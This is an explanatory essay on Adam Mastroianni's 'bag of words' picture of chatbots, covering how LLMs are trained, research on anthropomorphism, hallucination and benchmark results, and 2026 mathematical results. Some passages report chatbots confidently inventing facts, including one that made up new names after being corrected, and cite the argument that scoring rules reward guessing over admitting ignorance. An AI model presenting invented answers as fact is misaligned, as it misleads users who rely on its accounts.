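# Adam Mastroianni's essay "Bag of Words, Have Mercy on Us" and how to picture a large language model

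## What does the essay claim?

*Bag of words, have mercy on us* is a 2025 essay by Adam Mastroianni about how people picture chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Mastroianni argues that most people imagine something like a person inside the machine, and that this picture keeps misleading them. He proposes that they instead picture a bag that holds nearly all the words anyone has ever written and returns the most relevant ones when somebody puts words in.

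Mastroianni is an experimental psychologist who received a doctorate from Harvard in 2021 and now writes the newsletter Experimental History full-time. It comes out every other Tuesday and includes original studies and essays.

The essay probably came out between July and October 2025. Mastroianni released podcast versions of other pieces every second Tuesday from 13 May to 8 July, and other titles fill every fortnightly slot on the Experimental History podcast from 30 October. The essay therefore came out before December, when many programmers came across it. Around 8 December, a user called ntnbr posted a link to it on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with software developers, where it drew 328 points and 350 comments within a week. It ended the year as the fourth most viewed post on Experimental History.

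### How a chatbot produces its words

A chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A neural network is a long calculation, in this case one with billions of adjustable numbers. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

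Suppose the text so far is "The dog buried its", and the network gives "bone" a probability of 0.62, "toy" 0.11 and "head" 0.06, with the remaining 0.21 spread over tens of thousands of other tokens. The software then picks one token, usually by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. A 500-word answer takes six or seven hundred rounds. Because of the random draw, the same question can produce different answers.

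Training sets the adjustable numbers. Developers take an existing passage, have the network predict each token from the ones before it, and measure the error as −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the actual next token. If that token was "bone", with a probability of 0.62, the error is −ln 0.62, or about 0.48. If it was "treasure", with a probability of 0.001, the error is about 6.9. An algorithm then shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody enters rules of grammar or facts about dogs by hand, but the network can't reduce its error on passages about chemistry or tax law without absorbing much of what people write about those subjects.

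The first stage produces a base model, which only continues text. Given the prompt "What is the capital of Peru?", it may answer, or it may continue with "What is the capital of Chile?", since quizzes are common on the web. The later stages, which developers call post-training, turn the base model into an assistant that follows instructions. Developers train it on sample conversations with good answers, and then use reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The model produces many outputs, human raters or automatic checks score them, and the training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. An automatic check may test whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is right, or whether a program passes its tests. A post-trained model still produces one token at a time, but its probabilities now reflect what earned a reward as well as what someone on the internet would have written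 next.

Companies put their own instructions before the user's question, in a text called the system prompt that users don't normally see. It may contain the assistant's name, today's date, a list of available tools, and rules about tone or forbidden topics. The software joins the system prompt, the conversation so far and the new question into one long text, with markers to separate the speakers, and the model continues that text. When a chatbot gives its name or the correct date, it may just be repeating what the system prompt contains.

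An LLM produces some output for any input. Aphyr writes in *the future of everything is lies* that an LLM is linear algebra applied to a string of numbers, so it tends to complete a task even when it shouldn't. Getting a model to reply "I don't know" is itself a research problem. When a model instead presents a false statement as fact, researchers call the result a hallucination.

### From the person to the bag

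Mastroianni argues that people want to understand chatbots as people and can hardly stop themselves, because humans are "hopeless anthropomorphizers", meaning that they attribute human traits, such as thoughts, feelings or intentions, to things that are not human. They therefore bring to chatbots expectations that work well enough with humans, such as that someone who cites an article has presumably seen it, and that someone who can do a very hard thing can usually do a very easy one.

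Chatbots often violate these expectations. Mastroianni's examples are invented citations in social studies homework, a recommendation to put glue on pizza, and a machine that wins at Go but can't count the r's in "strawberry". These failures would be baffling in a person, because a student who makes up a citation knows it's cheating, and a Go master can count the letters in a word. Mastroianni concludes that chatbots keep surprising people because people wrongly picture a "little guy" inside the machine.

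Some of these examples are less surprising if we picture the model as a bag of words instead of a person. The words most relevant to a homework essay include ones that look like a citation, whether or not the cited article exists. A bag containing nearly everything contains jokes about pizza as well as recipes. The other two examples fit less neatly. The usual explanation for the strawberry mistake is that the word enters the network as a few tokens rather than ten letters, which nobody would guess from picturing a bag of words. The Go example concerns a different kind of system, since the programs that beat the champions learned from games of Go, not prose. Both cases still support the more general point that a machine with one ability may lack others that a person with that ability would have.

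The essay's case against picturing a chatbot as a person is stronger than its case for picturing it as a bag of words. If chatbots make mistakes that no person would make, the person is a bad guide to their mistakes. But this doesn't show that the bag is a good guide, because many other pictures fit the same examples. Commenters under ntnbr's post suggested a search engine that can remix its results, and a shoddy version of the Library of Babel, Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library that contains both truth and gibberish. Mastroianni's case for the bag is that it helps predict how well a chatbot will handle a subject. The first guess depends on whether people have written much about the subject, and written well.

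Mastroianni also compares trying to understand an LLM by the rules of human psychology to trying to understand Scrabble by the rules of Pictionary. In Pictionary, one player draws and the others guess what that player has in mind, so the game depends on reading another person's intentions. In Scrabble, players form valid words from letter tiles, and a word scores the same whatever anybody means by it. Someone who judged Scrabble players by Pictionary's rules might correctly conclude that they draw badly, but would learn nothing about the match.

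Mastroianni considers it "just an accurate description" to deny that the machines are human. He anticipates that readers who know the AI debate may take this as a put-down, and says that sceptics of AI do mean it as "a well-deserved insult". In his sense, "not a person" doesn't rank the machines below people or limit how useful they can be. A crane lifts more than any human, and nobody thinks less of the crane, or of themselves, because it isn't human. Mastroianni readily grants that a system filled with data on 170,000 proteins predicts rather well how proteins fold.

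### The other bag of words

The name "bag of words" causes some confusion because it already had a technical meaning, as a commenter under ntnbr's post complained. The bag-of-words model is an older technique in text analysis that counts the words in a text and ignores their order. LLMs do not work this way. WE1S's *Methods Issues & Limitations*, a note from a digital humanities project, gives an example of how much the technique discards. The project's software removes very common words and then counts the rest, so "I like the humanities" becomes one entry, "humanities", with a count of 1.

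Word order disappears just as completely:

| Text | bites | dog | man |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog bites man | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| man bites dog | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Three different words can stand in six orders, and all six give the same row of counts. Ten different words can stand in 3,628,800.

For some tasks, losing word order hardly matters. Counting words like "superb" and "dreadful" helps a great deal in sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones. The literary scholar Ted Underwood compared a word-counting model with BERT, an early neural language model from Google, on reviews that averaged 234 words. The older technique had one clear advantage because it could process each review whole, while Underwood had to split the reviews into 128-word segments for BERT.

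An LLM could not predict the next word well from word counts alone. It uses each token's position as well as its identity, and its prediction depends on the sequence so far. Given the text "Dog bites man. The one who needs a bandage is the", a competent LLM will make "man" more likely than "dog" as the next word. Swapping the two nouns in the first sentence should make "dog" more likely. A bag-of-words model would have to make the same prediction for both texts, because they contain the same words the same number of times.

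Mastroianni uses the bag metaphor to make a claim about what people have written and how much of it there is. Anyone who takes "bag" to mean a jumble will expect far too little of chatbots, which almost always return grammatical sentences. A jumble of words could not do that.

### How much the metaphor commits Mastroianni to

Mastroianni opens by saying he has no view on whether AI will kill everyone or make everyone rich. A reader can accept the bag-of-words metaphor and hold either opinion, or neither, because something can be dangerous or profitable without being a person.

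Mastroianni also doesn't offer a theory of how the network computes. He uses the phrase "most relevant words" without explaining how a model finds and arranges them. A good library also contains the relevant words, but it can't compose a letter from them. An LLM does this using the billions of numbers adjusted during training. Only those numbers remain afterward, not the texts themselves, although a model can reproduce some of the texts word for word. What counts as relevant also depends on post-training, in which raters and automatic checks help decide which words make a good reply. Mastroianni briefly allows for this stage when he imagines a chatbot from the year 1600 whose trainers punish it for unorthodox astronomy. One commenter at Experimental History planned to borrow the metaphor but change it to "bag of words and math", which is a fair amendment.

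The essay is also loose about its scope. Mastroianni mostly writes "AI" where "LLM" would be more exact, and he includes protein data in the bag along with prose. Another reader at Experimental History objected that "AI" also covers algorithms nobody has invented yet, some of which might amount to a new intelligent species, and that picturing those as a bag of words would be dangerously mistaken. The objection is sound, since how today's chatbots produce text doesn't settle what every future machine will be like. But it doesn't weaken the case against picturing a little guy inside ChatGPT, which doesn't depend on what future machines are like.

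Near the end of the essay, Mastroianni calls it unfortunate that computer scientists built something that "kinda looks like intelligence" before psychologists could work out what intelligence is.

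## Why do people see a person in a chatbot?

Mastroianni argues that chatbots set off mental abilities that evolved for dealing with other people. A reply in complete sentences feels as if somebody typed it, so users guess at what the chatbot is thinking, try to make a good impression and watch for cheating, as they would with any stranger. But he adds that humans, unlike moths, aren't stuck with the instincts natural selection gave them, and can choose how to think about a technology.

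There is very good evidence that people readily see persons where there are none, but much weaker evidence that evolution explains the habit or that a better metaphor corrects it.

### Moving triangles and an early chatbot

In the classic demonstration, *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed 34 students a silent film of about two and a half minutes. In the film, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. Heider and Simmel asked the students only to write down what happened. Thirty-three described the shapes as living things, nearly always people, and 19 told a connected story. In a typical story, a man goes to meet a girl, she turns up with another man, and the men fight. The remaining student described the film almost entirely in geometric terms, but she once called the large triangle "he".

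Heider and Simmel then told 36 other students to treat the shapes as people and asked what kind of person each one was. Thirty-five called the large triangle aggressive or something similar, and half thought the triangles were two men fighting over a woman. Another 44 students watched the film backwards. All but two still saw human actions, but their stories varied much more. In one, a man struggled with Evil over a woman, and in another, a prisoner escaped from an executioner.

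The students recognised a fight and a chase that Heider and Simmel had deliberately staged by moving cardboard shapes between exposures. The researchers used words like "fight" and "chase" themselves, because a purely geometrical description would have been too hard to follow. A student who wrote about jealous lovers presumably didn't believe that cardboard gets jealous, so the experiment is much stronger evidence of how people describe moving shapes than of what they believe about them.

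ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s, produced a similar reaction with text. It imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and replying with a stock phrase or the user's own words turned into a question. In 1976 Weizenbaum warned that very short exposure to it could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (quoted in Kashmir Hill's 2025 New York Times report, *Why Do A.I. Chatbots Use ‘I’?*). The psychologist Sherry Turkle, who worked with Weizenbaum, coined the term "Eliza effect" for people's tendency to convince themselves that a humanlike machine is more intelligent than it is. Weizenbaum was reporting his own observations, which are weaker evidence than a count of how many users reacted this way. Still, ELIZA could do almost nothing, so people don't need an impressive machine to start seeing a person in it.

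Well-informed people can also see a person in a chatbot. In *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, Gleick describes how Richard Dawkins, an evolutionary biologist who keeps up with the philosophy of consciousness, talked with Claude for hours in 2026 and gave it the text of his unfinished novel. Dawkins was so moved by the response that he told Claude it was conscious, even if it might not know it.

*How to dehumanize AI chatbots* (Elgan, 2026) cites a 2024 Sentience Institute survey in which 17% of US adults believed that sentient AI, meaning AI that can feel, already existed. Another 38% weren't sure. These are large minorities, but far smaller than the share of people who saw living things in Heider and Simmel's film, which was 33 out of 34.

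### Is the habit inborn?

The usual evolutionary explanation is that failing to notice a person was more dangerous than imagining one. An ancestor who mistook the wind for a prowler lost a few seconds, but one who ignored a real prowler might have died. If a missed prowler does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, it is better to react whenever the chance of a prowler is above 1 in 101, even though nearly all the alarms at that threshold will be false.

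This shows that jumpy ancestors would have done better, but not that natural selection built a special detector for persons, as some psychologists have proposed. People also spend their childhoods learning that whatever answers them in sentences is a person, and until recently that rule had hardly any exceptions. Someone who had only learned the rule would react to ChatGPT the same way. Heider and Simmel tested undergraduates, who had had many years to learn, so their results fit both explanations. The argument about jumpy ancestors also fits a noise in the dark better than a chatbot, whose users are in no hurry and can think again.

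Macrine (2026), in *The Embodied Hijack*, makes a different objection, that a misfiring detector would explain why the reaction is immediate, but not why it persists in people who know that the system has no mind. Macrine hypothesizes that, throughout human evolution, fluent conversation came only from living bodies that could be hurt and had to keep themselves alive, so the brain takes fluency as evidence of such a body. This too is an evolutionary hypothesis, but it can be tested, because it predicts that people's reactions will follow the signals a system gives, whatever they believe about it.

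If Macrine is right, Mastroianni's remedy may fail. Calling a chatbot a bag of words may change what users believe about it, but they still see the same friendly sentences in the same chat window. Macrine therefore recommends changing the interface instead of educating users.

An older theory gives more reason to think a metaphor could change how people see chatbots. *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) argues that people anthropomorphize more when ideas about humans come easily to mind and seem to fit, when they badly want to understand and predict something, and when they lack social connection. Chatbots meet all three conditions for some users, because they use human language, their answers are hard to predict, and some users are lonely. A good metaphor could help with prediction by offering an explanation that doesn't involve a mind, but it won't make anyone less lonely.

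Mastroianni also assumes that people use "theory of mind", the ability to work out what someone believes, wants or feels, on chatbots just as they do on each other. That is plausible, but *Exploring the relationship between anthropomorphism and theory‐of‐mind in brain and behaviour* leaves open whether anthropomorphism and theory of mind overlap completely or only in part.

### Names, voices and the word "I"

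One reader of the essay pointed out that companies have a strong interest in making people perceive a mind. They chose to sell their models as something to chat with, and to give them names and voices. There is evidence that such choices matter, at least for robots. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* cites studies in which humanlike voices and gestures led people to anthropomorphize robots.

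Hill gives an example of how much depends on a chatbot's design. When Hill's eight-year-old daughter asked ChatGPT about its favourite food, it answered pizza, giving as one reason that pizza is perfect for sharing with friends. Claude and Gemini began their answers to the same question by saying that they had no experience with food. All three are large language models trained on human writing, so the difference probably comes from how the companies trained and instructed them.

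The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman told Hill that this kind of chat is entertaining but "a deceit". In 2023 he objected to ChatGPT offering "my apologies" when it refused a request, and suggested it say instead that OpenAI had designed GPT-4 not to respond to such requests. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who shapes Claude's personality at Anthropic, defended the humanlike approach. Askell said that models learn from writing by and about humans, so they have a better model of being human than of being a tool. Askell also worried that a more tool-like Claude might fail to push back on dangerous requests, since people can use a spanner to build anything. The first argument is good, but the second is weaker, because Shneiderman's suggested sentence is a refusal that needs no personality.

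The science fiction author Ted Chiang explains the "I" differently, in an argument that Toohey (2026) summarises in *Ted Chiang argues an LLM chatbot is as conscious as Microsoft Word*. If someone asks a model for a conversation between Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan, it writes both parts, and nobody thinks it has brought either man to life. Chiang argues that if the characters are instead a helpful AI chatbot and a user, and a human types the user's lines, the chatbot is still as fictional as Caesar. This fits how the software works, since the model continues one long text with markers between the speakers. It also suggests that users are right to detect a personality in the text but wrong to assume that it belongs to somebody. The bag metaphor doesn't explain why the personality is there.

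Companies may have little reason to drop it. Lionel Robert, who studies robotics at the University of Michigan, told Hill that a robot that jokes and smiles will outsell a plain one. Shneiderman is more hopeful. In the 1970s some banks gave their cash machines a human face, the most famous being Tillie the All-Time Teller, and customers soon found they didn't need it. That seems a weak reason for optimism, because people want a cash machine to be quick, whereas many use chatbots for the conversation itself. Turkle thinks the word "I" matters less than the performance of empathy. If she is right, changing the pronoun wouldn't achieve much.

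### Does a less human picture improve judgment?

Hill writes that users "attribute higher credibility" to information from chatbots that present themselves as humanlike. Another reader of the essay, who had worked on research of this kind, said that making a model's output less repetitive led people to trust it more, because it seemed to have a more humanlike mind, but that some ways of reducing repetition made the output less accurate. The reader gave no figures. If the result holds up, people sometimes assume that output is more accurate because it seems more human.

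Mastroianni needs more than this, because trusting a chatbot less doesn't necessarily mean judging its answers better. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A user who believes every answer judges 80 of them correctly. A second user, who has heard that the machine is only a bag of words, rejects 30 answers at random. On average, that user rejects 24 correct answers and 6 false ones, and so judges only 62 of the 100 correctly. The metaphor has to help people doubt the false answers in particular.

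An experiment could test this by giving one group the bag picture and another the person picture, then counting how often each group accepts true answers and rejects false ones. Neither Heider and Simmel's film nor the experience with ELIZA is close to such a test, and Macrine's hypothesis is a reason to expect a disappointing result. So Mastroianni's claim that the bag is a better guide for users is a reasonable guess.

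### Masters, rivals and slaves

Mastroianni values the bag-of-words metaphor most because it stops people thinking about AI in terms of social status, since a bag of words has no rank. Once people personify AI, he argues, they treat it like a new kid at school and want to know whether it is cool and whether it is smarter than they are. As the machines improve, people ask more anxiously whether AI will be their master, rival or slave. Mastroianni thinks this can only end with people killing the machines or worshipping them.

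Mastroianni blames the name "artificial intelligence", which he calls the field's "original sin", for inviting people to measure machines against humans. Nobody calls a backhoe an "artificial digging guy". When people announce that a model is now as smart as an undergraduate or a PhD, he thinks they reveal more about their own psychology than about the machine. *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (Bender and Inie, 2026) goes well beyond the name, asking writers to describe what people build a system to do and to avoid grand metaphors about cognition.

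Names can lose their associations, though. A "computer" was once a person who did calculations for a living, but the word no longer brings a person to mind. Comparisons can be harmless too. Engineers rate engines in horsepower without thinking of them as horses, and an employer who is considering a machine has to compare its work with a person's.

Some evidence suggests that seeing a mind in something makes people value it more. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) analysed 2,399 online surveys in which people compared 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey covered all 78 pairs on a single question, such as which character was more able to feel pain. The answers fell along two dimensions. Experience, which includes hunger, fear and joy, accounted for 88% of the variation, and Agency, which includes planning and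 self-control, for 8%. The higher a character scored on either dimension, the more people tended to like it and want to save it from destruction.

But the two dimensions were linked to different moral judgments. How much a character deserved punishment for causing a death correlated mainly with Agency (0.82, against 0.22 for Experience). How painful it would be to harm the character correlated mainly with Experience (0.85, against 0.26 for Agency). These correlations rest on only 13 characters, none of them a chatbot. Still, they suggest that people who personify a chatbot may blame or pity it without competing with it. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) argue in *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone* that talking about chatbots as if they were responsible draws attention away from the companies that made them.

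The larger problem for Mastroianni's argument is that people can lose status to a tool without mistaking it for a person. Readers of the essay brought up John Henry, the steel-driver of American folklore who raced a steam drill and died. One reader said that people still lift weights for pleasure, and that chess has become more popular since computers mastered it. Another replied that there are far fewer steel-drivers than before the steam engine. Machines replace skill as well as muscle. According to the Computer History Museum's *Relax. Machines Already Took Our Jobs*, clockwork was playing melodies on church bells by the 11th century, and automated looms later took over the intricate skills of master weavers.

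A third reader mentioned Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016 and later retired. Lee said that losing to AI meant, in a sense, that "my entire world was collapsing". AlphaGo could not chat. Mastroianni could reply that Lee suffered because he saw the program as a rival, which is the role a match gives it. But Lee had built his life on being among the best at Go, and he would have been beaten just the same if he had thought of AlphaGo as a bag of moves.

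The argument still supports the narrower claim that a tool has no rank of its own, so it makes little sense to ask whether ChatGPT looks down on anyone. But a tool can change how people rank against each other, because some own it or use it well while others used to earn a living by doing what it does. One reader thought the real danger of personifying AI was that it serves as a sales pitch, persuading employers that they can do without their staff.

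## What does the picture predict, and has it been right?

Mastroianni gives three examples of using the bag of words picture to predict a chatbot's answers. A chatbot should easily list the ten worst transport disasters in North America, because people document disasters thoroughly. It should have trouble with "Who reassigned the species *Brachiosaurus brancai* to its own genus, and when?", because few people have written about it. If asked for the most important lessons for life, it should produce nothing outright false, only "fake-deep pablum", because he thinks most writing on the subject is like that.

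A well-read person might do about as well on all three. Such a person could name several disasters, wouldn't know who renamed the dinosaur, and might well offer a stranger platitudes about life. The two pictures lead to different predictions only when the answer is missing. A person who doesn't know the answer normally admits it, while a bag returns the most relevant words it has, true or not. So the essay's most useful prediction is that chatbots will confidently make up answers to obscure questions.

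### A palaeontologist tests a chatbot

The correct answer to the dinosaur question is Mike Taylor, in 2009. *A Re-Evaluation of Brachiosaurus altithorax (Dinosauria, Sauropoda)* (Taylor, 2009) found at least 26 features that distinguish the bones of the African species from those of the American one. The original case for putting them in the same genus had rested on four shared features. "Paul, in 1988" would have been close, because Gregory Paul suggested the name *Giraffatitan* for the African species that year. *Your Brachiosaurus Is Not a Brachiosaurus* (2019) explains that the naming rules obliged Taylor to use Paul's name.

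In February 2025 Taylor asked a chatbot the question and wrote about the result on the blog Sauropod Vertebra Picture of the Week, in a post that Mastroianni's essay links to. According to a reader at Experimental History, the chatbot named people who had played no part in the renaming, and when Taylor objected, it invented new ones. A commenter on Taylor's post then tried a fuller prompt with a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and got the right answer.

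The bag picture doesn't easily explain this result. People had written no more about *Brachiosaurus brancai* by the second attempt than by the first, so a shortage of words can't be the whole reason for the failure. But the commenter changed both the prompt and the model, so we can't tell which made the difference, and one correct answer may be luck. The question is now nearly useless as a test because Taylor's post, Mastroianni's essay and the discussions of both have put many more words about it on the web.

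An earlier test fits the bag-of-words picture better. Taylor (2024) asked Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, who described *Xenoposeidon*, another dinosaur, when and where. Its answer contained eight separate statements, all plausible to a non-specialist and all false. It described a nearly complete skull and several vertebrae that a team had found in Brazil in 1998. The real fossil is one partial vertebra, which Philip James Rufford found near Hastings, in England, shortly before 1893. Presumably the model was trained on little text about *Xenoposeidon* but plenty about other dinosaur discoveries, so it described a typical one.

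### Rare facts and bland answers

A couple of questions about dinosaurs prove little, but larger studies point the same way. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, which is close to a direct measurement of how much the bag contains on that question. The model BLOOM answered roughly 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

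The bag-of-words picture doesn't explain why a model guesses when it could admit ignorance. Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI attribute much of this guessing to how tests are scored in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. If the test also took off a point for each wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average. How often a model makes things up therefore depends partly on what its developers reward, and two models with the same gaps in their knowledge may do it at very different rates.

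Web search also changes the prediction. When a chatbot searches, the software adds the pages it finds to the text that the model continues, so one good page can be enough for a correct answer. For *Brachiosaurus brancai*, the summary of Taylor's paper would be enough. Kandpal and colleagues found that supplying relevant documents made accuracy depend much less on how many of them were in the training data. But search can also supply bad pages. In 2024, Google's search assistant recommended glue on pizza after picking up an old joke from Reddit, so search helped cause one of the errors Mastroianni uses to introduce the bag.

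The prediction about platitudes is harder to check, since nobody can mark an answer about life's lessons right or wrong. One small experiment suggests that the bag only partly explains bland answers. In *A small experiment in academic writing*, Poy (2026) gave Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheapest models, a one-sentence request for 1,500 words on the historiography of labour in Argentina before 1930. Poy, who knows the subject very well, found no glaring errors but judged the text imprecise, very superficial and bland, and often a bit misleading. Historians of Argentine labour presumably don't write mostly platitudes, so someone picturing a bag of words would have expected false details instead. Poy also had AI write a second text on the subject, and was much less sure that readers would recognise it as machine-written. The choice of model and the instructions probably matter as much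 as what people have written.

### Easy questions that models get wrong

*Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions. One asks how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions form 136 groups of four, each an original and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

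The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required them to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants, the same five averaged 85.8%. The top scorer, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%, and a weaker model outside the five scored 18.6%. Part of the drop is expected from repetition alone, because a model that is right 97% of the time, independently on each try, gets four in a row right only 89% of the time.

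These scores don't measure how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and if a failure on it would shock people.

The bag metaphor doesn't explain the inconsistency. Given four tries, the top five models could solve every group of questions, so they had what they needed to answer them. The random sampling of tokens, which the metaphor leaves out, better explains why a model can succeed on one try and fail on the next.

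Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text. A bag of words has no obvious place for pictures. Mastroianni could answer that people rarely write down what everyone can see, so the bag contains very little about which mugs are steaming. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) gives this some support. The best of its 39 models, GPT-5.5, scored only 55.9% on visual tests designed for people. Models did badly on tasks that involve visualising objects in space, but well on Bongard problems, which ask what one set of pictures has in common that another set lacks, probably because researchers have studied such puzzles so much.

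Other failures are harder to explain by a shortage of text. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) set 85 visual problems, many of which involve counting shapes or regions in an image. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5 solved nine of the 85, and Claude Fable 5, which does very well on coding and reasoning tests, solved three. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses, using 2,876 questions filtered to remove ambiguous ones. The bag surely contains plenty about counting shapes, but these models seem to lack a reliable way to get the information from an image, and more text wouldn't give them one.

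People either do such tasks almost perfectly or, if they lack the necessary ability, do no better than chance. Models often score somewhere in between. Like the strawberry mistake, this is stronger evidence against picturing a model as a person than for picturing it as a bag of words.

### Can you fill the bag with it?

Mastroianni also uses the metaphor to forecast progress. To guess whether AI will get better at something, he suggests asking "can you fill the bag with it?" Protein folding passes this test because researchers had plenty of data to put in, and mediocre science passes too. Mastroianni thought AI would soon be able to complete a low-quality research project on its own, though he doubts this would help, because a million times more bad science would leave us where we are now.

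He expects much more trouble with great science. He imagines a chatbot built in 1600. Asked whether the Earth moves, it would have replied that experts had considered the possibility and ruled it out, and its trainers would have punished any other answer. Some of the words needed for a correct account didn't exist yet. Good ideas often look stupid at first, which is a problem for "a bag of words that contains all of yesterday's good ideas".

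Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg make a similar argument in *Theory Is All You Need*, which the Vatican Observatory quotes at length. They imagine an LLM trained on everything people had written by 1633, the year of Galileo's trial. Two thousand years of texts that put the Earth at the centre would vastly outnumber those by Copernicus and his followers, so the model's output would describe Galileo as delusional and would be far more likely to endorse the astrology of Tycho Brahe. Felin and Holweg conclude that an LLM produces true claims only because people happened to write them more often than false ones.

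This claim goes further than Mastroianni's, and the argument for it is weaker. An LLM's predictions depend on the text so far, so it doesn't always give the most common opinion. The model of 1633 could have continued a passage from Copernicus with further arguments for a moving Earth. Most scholars of the time found no good reason to prefer those arguments to the majority view, and the model might have had none either.

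Mastroianni's version survives this objection because it also depends on missing concepts. Critics asked why, if the Earth moves, a stone dropped from a tower doesn't land far behind it. A good answer needs the idea that the stone keeps the motion it shared with the tower, which physicists worked out fully only in the century after 1600. The telescopic observations that helped Galileo's case didn't exist in 1600 either, and nobody could have got them by reading older books.

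### The mathematics of 2026

In 2026, AI systems solved several famous mathematical problems whose solutions weren't in any book. One dates to 1946, when Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows barely faster than *n*, meaning that for any ε above zero, it stays below *n*^(1+ε) once *n* is large enough. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026).

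This result is strong evidence against Felin and Holweg's claim. Mathematicians had been repeating Erdős's conjecture for eighty years, and a model that could only mirror the most common view would have repeated it too.

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another using polynomial formulas. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume near a given point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, other polynomial formulas can undo the map. A counterexample found with the AI model Fable showed that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Anyone can check such a counterexample by calculating the determinant and finding two different points that the map sends to the same place. Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the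 counterexample was extremely quick to verify and that brute force was highly unlikely to find it.

In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. Until this is settled, the proof is weaker evidence of what a model can find without human help than the other two results are.

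A commenter under the Hacker News post *Bag of words, have mercy on us* argued in 2025 that LLMs must fail at long chains of reasoning because every step adds another chance of error. If each step is right 99% of the time, an unchecked chain of 1,000 steps comes out right about once in 23,000 attempts. But proof-checking software can reject a bad step, and the model can try again. This checking and retrying probably explains more of the recent progress in mathematics than the number of mathematical texts in the bag does.

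### Can anything refute the rule?

Months before these results, a Hacker News user called tibbar complained that people could stretch the phrase "in the training data" to cover anything. LLMs had already solved new problems from international mathematics and programming contests, which were in the data only under "a very, very abstract definition". tibbar pointed out that earlier models had needed to see the answer itself, and failed if someone reworded the puzzle slightly, whereas newer ones only needed to have seen a certain strategy before. A defender of the bag can reply that it contains lots of mathematics problems. But tibbar expected people to say one day that all white-collar work had been in the training data, which would make the metaphor useless.

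Another user, Kim_Bruning, reported asking Claude to write working code for new instruction sets. An instruction set is the list of basic commands a processor can execute, and players can design their own in the computer game *Turing Complete*. Nobody can have published programs for a processor that a player has just invented, so Claude can't have retrieved them. Kim_Bruning gave no figures for how often the code worked. Even if it always did, a defender of the picture could say that the bag contains many programs for other processors and that Claude adapted those, which is the kind of stretching tibbar objected to.

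The objection is right about the rule as Mastroianni states it. If "fill the bag with it" means that existing texts must contain the answer, mathematical results from 2026 show the rule is false. If it only means that existing texts must contain useful techniques, the rule excludes almost nothing, because human discoveries also build on earlier techniques.

The best reply is to narrow the rule to say that AI will do well wherever existing concepts are enough to recognise success, and badly where progress depends on new ones. Mathematicians can check a proof using concepts they already have. Erdős's 1946 question made clear what would count as an answer, and the model had to find one. Nobody in 1600 could have checked Galileo's view in this way.

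This version could turn out to be false. If an LLM trained only on texts from before 1600 answered the objection about the falling stone with a workable idea of inertia, then used that idea to defend a moving Earth, that would be very strong evidence against the reply. A failure would mean much less, because far less text survives from before 1600 than developers use to train a modern model, and a model trained on so little might fail at nearly everything. A cut-off of 1900, with relativity as the target, would allow much more text. Researchers would still have to keep out later prefaces and editors' notes, which could reveal the answer.

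A current model could also refute the reply by proposing a scientific concept that experts at first dismiss and later adopt because it explains new observations. In mathematics, an AI might introduce a definition that mathematicians later use to solve other problems. Anyone betting on this should agree beforehand on who will judge what counts as new, because people can interpret "new concept" as loosely as "in the training data".

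## Is a modern model more than a bag of words?

Published replies that name Mastroianni are hard to find. Most criticism of the essay comes from readers' comments at Experimental History and under ntnbr's post on Hacker News. Longer arguments appear in essays that respond to other people with similar views. Some of those arguments don't apply to Mastroianni, because he never says that chatbots are useless.

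### Does later training make a difference?

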